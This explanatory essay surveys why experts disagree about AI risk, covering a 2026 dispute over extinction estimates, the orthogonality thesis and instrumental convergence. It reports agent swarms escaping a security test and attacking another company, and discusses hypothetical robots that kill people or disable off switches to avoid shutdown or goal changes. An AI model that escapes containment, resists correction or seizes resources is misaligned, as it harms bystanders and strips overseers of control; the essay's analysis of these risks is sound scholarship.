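# Why experts disagree about whether advanced AI would be benign

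## What are experts disagreeing about?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms skilled humans at nearly all mental work. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press article, that experts still have no agreed estimate of the danger. The article also recounts two early warnings. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Less than ten years later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would not be able to stop them.

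Knowledge of the technology does not settle the matter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest thing to a Nobel Prize, for the neural-network methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about where it leads. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports. (In the interview itself, LeCun's "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The headline moved the phrase to extinction.)

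### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned on September 8, 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than any human and can improve itself. He said the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that those at Anthropic continue because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

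Much of the thread is testimony about what colleagues believe. It contains no probability, although Veiga attributes an estimate of 10% over the next decade to Coxon's posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a similar figure in a reply to Coxon on X. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to match. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track to". Marcus (2026) reproduces the post in full in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

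Press coverage changed the post slightly. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "greater than", though the article also reported that Hubinger considers present risks low. Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Anthropic is not on a path to a solution, which is firmer than the post's "not clearly on track". The same article is more careful about Coxon, saying that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under but never called it fake.

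Hubinger's number also covers less than existential catastrophe, which many forecasters ask about. That term includes human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. Someone could consistently put extinction at 3% and existential catastrophe at 15%. Hubinger also set a ten-year limit, so the estimate depends partly on how soon anyone builds a system capable of causing such a catastrophe.

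On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the debate with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was a conditional warning about a very expensive disaster, and people who took it for another forecast of extinction, like Hubinger's, misread it. Amodei's remedy was also conditional, starting with outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination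 among democracies, then coordination worldwide, with training continuing throughout. Coxon had gone further, suggesting that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Several people published responses saying they were not persuaded, for quite different reasons. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert measurement. This is a fair point about how such figures sound, but it applies equally to a confident 0.1%, so it cannot by itself show that the danger is small.

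Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, accepted the thread as good evidence of what insiders think, but doubted that insiders know much about how the world works outside their speciality. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need a way to kill everyone, and said he had never seen anyone describe one with any sophistication. The journalist Carl Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence.

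LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor system design. Some security professionals made a milder claim. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice was the more achievable first step. He declined to predict the future and granted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

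### Four attitudes, and the view that there is none

Franzen's reply is about what an AI would be like. A system's attitude toward humans is the way its goals or dispositions make it treat people, whether or not it feels anything. The attitude might be caring, obedient, indifferent or hostile.

Suppose a port authority puts an AI in charge of its cranes, trucks and berths and tells it to move as many containers a day as possible. On a calm morning, all four versions of this AI look the same because they all move containers. Then a gale starts while crews are still working on deck.

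A caring AI stops the cranes because the crews' safety matters to it in its own right, and it still refuses to continue when a manager worried about penalty clauses orders it to. An obedient AI does what the managers want, so it stops if they would want it to and works through the gale if they insist. An indifferent AI decides by how many containers it expects to move. It may well stop, since an accident would close the berth for two days, but it carries on if it expects to move more containers that way. It then treats a manager's attempt to switch it off as another stoppage that would reduce the total. A hostile AI wants the crews hurt and would move fewer containers to hurt them.

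Some people reject the exercise because they see AI as a tool, which has no attitude. On this view, the port has bought a scheduling program, and if the program injures someone, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction and didn't account for the weather. LeCun comes close to this view. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he said the trouble was that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, leaked. Amodei wrote that the same agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The two men could accept identical logs of what the agents did and still disagree about whether an agent that reaches its assigned goal by means nobody requested has done what people asked of it. In the port example, people who see the AI as a tool and people who see it as indifferent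 may predict the same behavior during the gale. Their predictions would differ if someone tried to switch the program off, because a tool has no stake in staying on.

Most concerned experts fear a powerful AI that is indifferent to people, and they write little about the hostile machines familiar from films. Wiener had already warned that machines would have their own objectives and that people would be in no position to interfere. The fears of Coxon and Hubinger, as Hall describes them, centre on the difficulty of matching a model's apparent objectives to what humans want, and a mismatch requires no malice. Marcus accuses the worried camp of imagining a war between humans and machines while knowing nothing about war. But an indifferent system would not need to consider itself at war with anyone. It would harm people as a side effect of pursuing its objectives, as dredging a port harms the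 seabed. Someone still has to answer Marcus's question of how these side effects would kill everyone.

An obedient port AI is only as benign as the port authority it obeys. This worries Franzen, who thinks it is much more likely that some humans will send AI on destructive missions against others than that AI will exterminate people on its own. Amodei lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control. So people can agree that AI will do as its owners say and still disagree about whether that is reassuring.

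### What "benign" runs together

Whether advanced AI would be benign depends on what the system would pursue, whether it could prevail if people opposed it, and whether people would notice and correct a fault in time. People can mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the whole, which is one reason the September replies failed to address each other's arguments.

Franzen's main claim is about what the system would pursue. He also doubts that it could prevail, because humanity would have other powerful AIs, aligned with people, to fight on its side. Marcus's chief doubt is also about whether it could prevail. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne, who told Hall about the power of 10,000 agents working together, leans the other way, at least on whether they could break through defences. Aggarwal says a motivated, smart collective will at some point "figure out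 a way".

Experts who worry about advanced AI still disagree about whether its problems can be corrected in time. Neither Amodei nor Lifland thinks a carelessly built superintelligence would be harmless, but they disagree about how long it takes to learn to build one carefully. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had already rejected the belief that doom is inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and holds that builders can make the risks very small by making the right choices. His September essay suggested that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American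 lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks that safety probably requires an international deal and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

People also disagree about whether superintelligence will be built at all. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence. They don't need a view about whether it would go well, but they will tell a pollster that the risk is low, as will people who expect it to be benign.

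A single probability hides this structure. Two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, might each say that advanced AI, if somebody builds it, has a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe. Ruth puts a 25% chance on the system pursuing something badly at odds with human interests, an 80% chance on it being able to prevail if it did, and a 50% chance on people failing to correct it in time if both held. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%. Omar thinks bad goals are likely and human defences are strong, so his figures are 80%, 25% and 50%, which also multiply to 10%.

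If an experiment convinced them both that such a system would certainly have bad goals, Ruth's estimate would rise to 40%, but Omar's would rise only to 12.5%. Proof that the system could prevail would instead raise Omar's to 40% and Ruth's to 12.5%. A survey that recorded only their original answers would have listed them as agreeing.

### Cruxes and hidden assumptions

The claim about goals matters so much to Ruth that it may be a crux for her, meaning that if she changed her mind about it, she would also change her mind about the main question. Cruxes are hard to identify from published arguments because people write down every reason they have. Marcus doubts that machines are trying to take over, denies that they are superintelligent yet, mentions that we might unplug them, and then says that extinction would not follow even so. Refuting any one of these points would not refute the others.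 If Franzen stopped believing that intelligent machines would be benevolent, he could still fall back on the friendly AIs. An essay also presents the reasons its author expects to persuade others, which may not be the ones the author's own opinion depends on.

Coxon and LeCun each rely on an assumption that their argument needs but that they do not state. Coxon predicts that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", and reports that their builders think they could kill everyone, but never explains why a system with such power would use it against people. LeCun replies that the fix for leaky sandboxes is better sandboxes, which assumes that better sandboxes will keep holding agents much more capable than the ones that got out. Either assumption may be true, but an opponent would want to question it first.

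Critics complain that the worried side's longest arguments rest on hidden or unexamined premises. The Argument finds three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and two equally important implicit ones. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of having "unexamined premises" and of building its conclusion into the definition of intelligence. People can also disagree about whether a premise is hidden. Amodei called the idea that an AI would be single-mindedly devoted to one narrow goal a "hidden assumption", but a contributor to *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, protested that it was "a carefully argued conclusion".

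Most of the public arguments rest on assumptions about four questions. The first is whether intelligence brings concern for people with it. The orthogonality thesis is that it need not, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second is whether many different final goals would give a system reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The third is whether training gives a system the values its makers intend, and the fourth is whether competition and profit favour AI that serves people.

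## Does intelligence bring concern for people with it?

Ordinary experience lends some support to Franzen's expectation that a very intelligent AI would value humanity. Clever people tend to learn faster and reason better, and one would expect this to include reasoning about right and wrong. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, puts the case well before rejecting it. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. If intelligence helped Einstein and his colleagues see what was wrong with Nazism, a far greater intelligence ought to see what is wrong with killing everyone. The example is weakened by the fact that many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and had other reasons to oppose the Nazis. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine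 a Moral Machine?*, suspect that people already tacitly assume something like this about AI.

### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the two axes of a graph. A mind could in principle exist at almost any point on that graph, combining almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.

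A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". So a very intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser, which became the stock example, would turn people into paperclips too, because they contain matter it could use.

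Bostrom allows exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, from a weak version, in which almost any pairing can exist in some environment. The paper's counterexamples, in which an AI has strategic reasons to rewrite its own goals, count only against the strong version.

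The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act, which supports the thesis. Two people may know that the last ferry leaves at six, but only the one who wants to go home will run for it. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth, including moral truths, and still not care about people.

Bostrom doesn't think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if beliefs alone could motivate action, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also lack the beliefs that would motivate it, or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also uses Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man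 could still be superb at planning.

### Possible, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three claims: that a highly intelligent mind with no concern for people is possible, that such a mind is as easy to build as a benign one, and that the minds people actually build are likely to be of this kind. Bostrom argues for the first claim, but his argument doesn't establish the other two. Two things can both be possible without being equally easy to build. Physics may allow a bridge made of playing cards, but a steel one is far easier to build. The easier thing to build also isn't always what people build. A bridge that falls down is easier to build than one that stands, yet nearly all bridges stand because their builders want them to and know how to check.

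Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. A reader commenting on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, agrees that some pairings of intelligence and goals are much easier to build than others, but raises the possibility that the easy ones include good values. Deciding between these views requires evidence about how people build AI, which the graph doesn't provide. In his abstract in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong goes further than Bostrom, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad spectrum of goals, though this is still a claim about what people can do.

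Writers worried about AI often argue that because an intelligent system could lack beneficial goals, it will lack them. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) start from the premise that any intelligence is compatible with any type of goal and conclude that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically". The premise supports only the weaker claim that they may not. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects stronger examples. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing a scenario he associates with Bostrom's work, wrote that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of minds without a specific reason. But companies train AI to be helpful rather than drawing minds at random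 from that space, and this training is a specific reason, though it may not be a good enough one.

The same post describes two polls on what the thesis means. In one, 14 of 16 people chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is.

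Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely only on the thesis, though Aaronson, in a blog post with the same title as their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why today's mostly helpful chatbots should give no comfort, he gave reasons based on training and a comparison with human evolution, which are at least the right kind of reasons for a forecast.

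Optimists make the opposite mistake. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) writes that Bostrom's thesis "does not apply" to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. Heylighen argues that such a model, if asked to design a paperclip factory, would never propose human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen may be right about this family of existing machines, but Bostrom was writing about possible ones.

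Heylighen has another argument that does apply to possible minds. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible versions. Heylighen argues that no mind could check them all against a single goal, so any intelligence needs many built-in or learned values to judge what is relevant. This seems a good argument that intelligent minds need shortcuts. It's much less clear why those shortcuts must include concern for people, since the game-playing program AlphaZero finds superhuman chess moves without any such concern.

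ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying, in one sentence, that a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. Calling the machine stupid is a choice of words and doesn't limit what it could do. His prediction about society is the part that offers some comfort.

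### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

Some philosophers think that moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, and that nobody could fully understand why torture is wrong and remain indifferent to it. On this view, an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would stop being willing to kill for them once it became wise enough to understand why that is wrong.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that three things must be true for intelligence to bring concern for people with it. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (which Häggström calls moral cognitivism), and learning them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall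 Order. Without internalism, a machine could recognize that killing is objectively wrong and still act on some other goal, such as making paperclips.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% could therefore hold both views. The share would be about 27% if the two opinions were independent, but Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make it lower.

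Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. *The domain of orthogonality*, an essay on LessWrong, counters that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. An agent that can't comprehend moral facts also fits badly with Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which defines a superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom", and adds that it could easily surpass humans in moral thinking.

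### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this tension to object to the argument for existential risk, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, they argue, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level, and humans can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having. They say the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk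 doesn't follow from them.

Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine imagine it working out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. To reason about being turned off, the machine must already be able to look beyond its task, and they see no reason why it should stop before questioning the task itself.

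Häggström answers that all intelligence is instrumental and that the line between the off switch and the worth of Go is not arbitrary, because only the off switch affects how many games the machine wins. The machine could think about whether its goal is a good one, but its only standard for judging would be that same goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it led to, and would nearly always keep its current goal.

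A paperclip maximiser might change its goal under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that promises to destroy every paperclip if the maximiser refuses to change its goal, and to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström admits that this defence is slightly circular. It assumes that a mind can have one stable final goal by which it judges everything else, and a believer in the Tall Order would deny that. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, had already pointed out that Bostrom relies on the same assumption. People don't seem to work this way, since they weigh their ambitions against one another and sometimes drop one. Häggström attributes this to human confusion about what we want. Dung suggests comparing an AI's final goal with the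 drives for food and air, which people do not revise, and adds that an AI need not resemble a human. These answers leave it possible for an AI to have a single fixed goal, but they don't show that the AI people build will have one.

### Knowing without caring

Dung's main reply is that a mind can understand morality without being motivated by it. An ethics professor might write excellent papers and give good advice but feel no pull to follow it. A strict internalist would say that this professor is not sincerely making moral judgements. The internalist must then say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting". The reply works if internalism is a rule about what counts as a moral judgement, which is how Dung reads it. Someone who thinks that real understanding changes what a mind wants will say that the machine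 has not understood that killing is wrong.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. He bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, a highly capable AI would tend to acquire ethical sensitivity as it learned, and removing that sensitivity would damage its other abilities. This does not rule out the possibility Bostrom describes, but it casts doubt on the idea that uncaring minds are as easy to build as caring ones.

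Dung replies with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score that its builders set. Researchers can train systems to excel at almost any score, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points without playing the game properly. Dung grants that nobody knows whether the very broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on any score at all.

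Even a machine that knew the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for people, because the right thing to do might not be good for them. Suppose the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. Häggström recounts Bostrom's observation that a superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that feels the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would kill us all. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies become hedonium. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it.

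Humans can hold such views too. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Franzen's hope therefore depends on morality being discoverable and motivating, and also favorable to humanity.

### How much depends on the thesis

Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect benign AI. Pinker says that people who imagine AI taking over have confused intelligence with a will to power, which happen to occur together in humans. This is close to Bostrom's separation of intelligence from motives, but Pinker finds it reassuring, because if intelligence brings no particular goals, it brings no bad ones, and designers can choose the goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* sets out the hopeful case: the vast majority of developers want AI whose motives are compatible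 with human life, so if such AI is about as easy to build as any other, most advanced AI will have such motives. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that even an AI with alien motivations can follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. A pessimist who accepts the thesis still has to show that designers will fail to give AI the goals they choose, or that most goals would lead it to seek power.

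Someone can reject the thesis and still worry. Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. An AI might also become dangerous before it becomes wise. Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being better in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. Such a system might not know enough ethics to stop itself.

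Doubting the thesis lowers a person's estimate of the risk only in proportion to the doubt. Suppose Ruth was taking the thesis for granted when she put a 25% chance on an advanced AI having badly wrong goals, and she now gives a one-in-five chance that intelligence brings concern for people. Her 25% falls to 20%, and her estimate of existential catastrophe falls from 10% to 8%. She would have to be nearly certain that the thesis was false to dismiss the risk on that basis.

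Being certain that the thesis is true doesn't settle much either. Häggström, who defends it and doubts the Tall Order, wrote in 2021 that he put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept the thesis, but they expect everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Häggström's figure is lower partly because it allows for the chance that nobody builds one, and the rest of the gap must come from assumptions other than the thesis.

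## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

Pinker finds it reassuring that intelligence doesn't come with any goals, including a wish to dominate others. People who worry about AI reply that an AI could be dangerous without that wish. They argue that it would need to keep running and have resources to achieve almost any goal, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence, and that people can get in the way of both. If they are right, even an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous.

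### From a chess robot to Bostrom's list

In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that AI systems would have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good opponents.

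*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains how that goal could lead to murder. An unplugged robot can't win chess games, so the robot acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist. Its goal covers only chess, so nothing in that goal counts against killing someone. The same reasoning leads it to break into computers for processing power and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

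These steps follow if the robot has only one goal and works out how best to achieve it over its whole future. Omohundro knew that much depended on the robot having a single goal. He proposed giving AI cooperative goals and subjecting it to laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

Omohundro defended the other condition in his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and never ending up better off. An AI that could improve itself would look for flaws like this and remove them. Omohundro expected it to end up like the rational agent of economic theory, which assigns every outcome a utility and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom thinks the pressure to become this consistent is weaker, because an agent that never meets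 anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

Bostrom's own list has five convergent means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and more resources. Each would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with many different aims file tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble rather than because they feel an urge to file.

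Bostrom also set limits on his argument that later summaries often leave out. All five means have drawbacks, and an agent will pursue them only as far as the benefits are greater. For example, once a sea squirt larva has attached itself permanently to a suitable rock, it digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks easy ways to do so, or if rivals of similar power have already taken what there is. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no rivals, for which even a modest goal might not limit the resources it seeks. After making the 32 paperclips it wanted, it could keep recounting them to be sure, and keep acquiring resources for the recounts as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

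### The coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected the fear of an AI takeover. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolutionary history as often violent primates. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and does not by itself produce a wish to rule. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. AI never went through natural selection, so they saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct.

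This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines will be ambitious because intelligent primates are. But Omohundro's argument about a chess robot doesn't depend on instincts, and critics on Facebook soon raised this point with LeCun. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been arguing against LeCun's position for years. In 2016, his *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* criticized people who say we can just switch the machines off, on the grounds that a superintelligence would think of that too.

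Russell then offered a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

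If there is a 1% chance that the human will intervene, a robot that leaves the button alone delivers the coffee 99% of the time, and a robot that presses it delivers the coffee every time. Pressing is better however small that chance is, assuming that pressing has no downside. Zador disputed that assumption. He said that people retaliate, and that they might build robots whose only job is to protect humans from other robots. If pressing the button brought a 2% chance of retaliation that stopped the delivery, the robot would do better to leave the button alone.

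Russell answered that pressing the button was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. He was right, and his example shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a built-in instinct. But it doesn't show how often that reason would lead a machine to kill, because that depends on drawbacks Russell left out. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch and leave everyone alive. This didn't reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

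LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. A car without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody would build one. He added that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. If safeguards failed, he said, engineers could add new terms to the objective, much as societies use education to correct people and laws to correct companies. This should be easier with machines, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. As a last resort, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first.

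LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from the same case. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped choosing what to show people based on expected clicks. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company dealing with bad side effects after they appeared.

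LeCun assumed that people will notice a bad objective before it does irreparable harm, and that the machine will let them change it. Omohundro's checkers example casts doubt on the second assumption. If the argument for instrumental convergence is right, a system capable enough to understand a correction has a reason to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, questioned the first assumption. He wrote that as agents become more powerful, each mistake in their objectives does more harm and leaves less time to react.

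Russell assumed that builders would keep giving machines a fixed objective, that the objective would omit much of what people care about, and that the machine would pursue it as far as it could. He did not think any of this was inevitable. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and therefore avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. Both men thought the danger came from how AI is designed, but LeCun expected ordinary engineering to remove it, while Russell thought the standard way of designing AI had to be replaced.

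Bengio suggested that LeCun, Zador and Russell might also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, but that Russell would not, because of what was at stake. If Bengio is right, some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on how machines behave.

### Counting goals

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air." Turner thought the debaters should have specified a task environment and the objectives an agent might have, then asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy. Turner and colleagues did this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

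In a toy case, an AI can either shut itself down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what the AI values, so we can draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best 75% of the time. If staying on gave the AI a choice of 99 end states, it would be best 99% of the time. When the AI stays on, it does so to reach the end state it values most, not because it values survival.

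The general result concerns what mathematicians call a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out, the power an agent has in a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

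Here *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onward if it acted perfectly, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which doesn't measure the agent's ability to shape the future. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power in this sense is how well we could expect an agent to do from a given position without knowing its goal.

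Turner and colleagues then compare two choices that lead to separate regions, each of which the agent can reach only through that region's choice. They prove that if the first region contains a copy of the second, differing only in the labels on the states, then entering the first is at least as likely to be optimal for "most" reward functions. In the toy case, the three open end states contain a copy of the single shutdown state. "Most" is defined by taking any beliefs about the rewards and shuffling which state gets which reward in every possible way. The larger region is more likely to be optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller region is.

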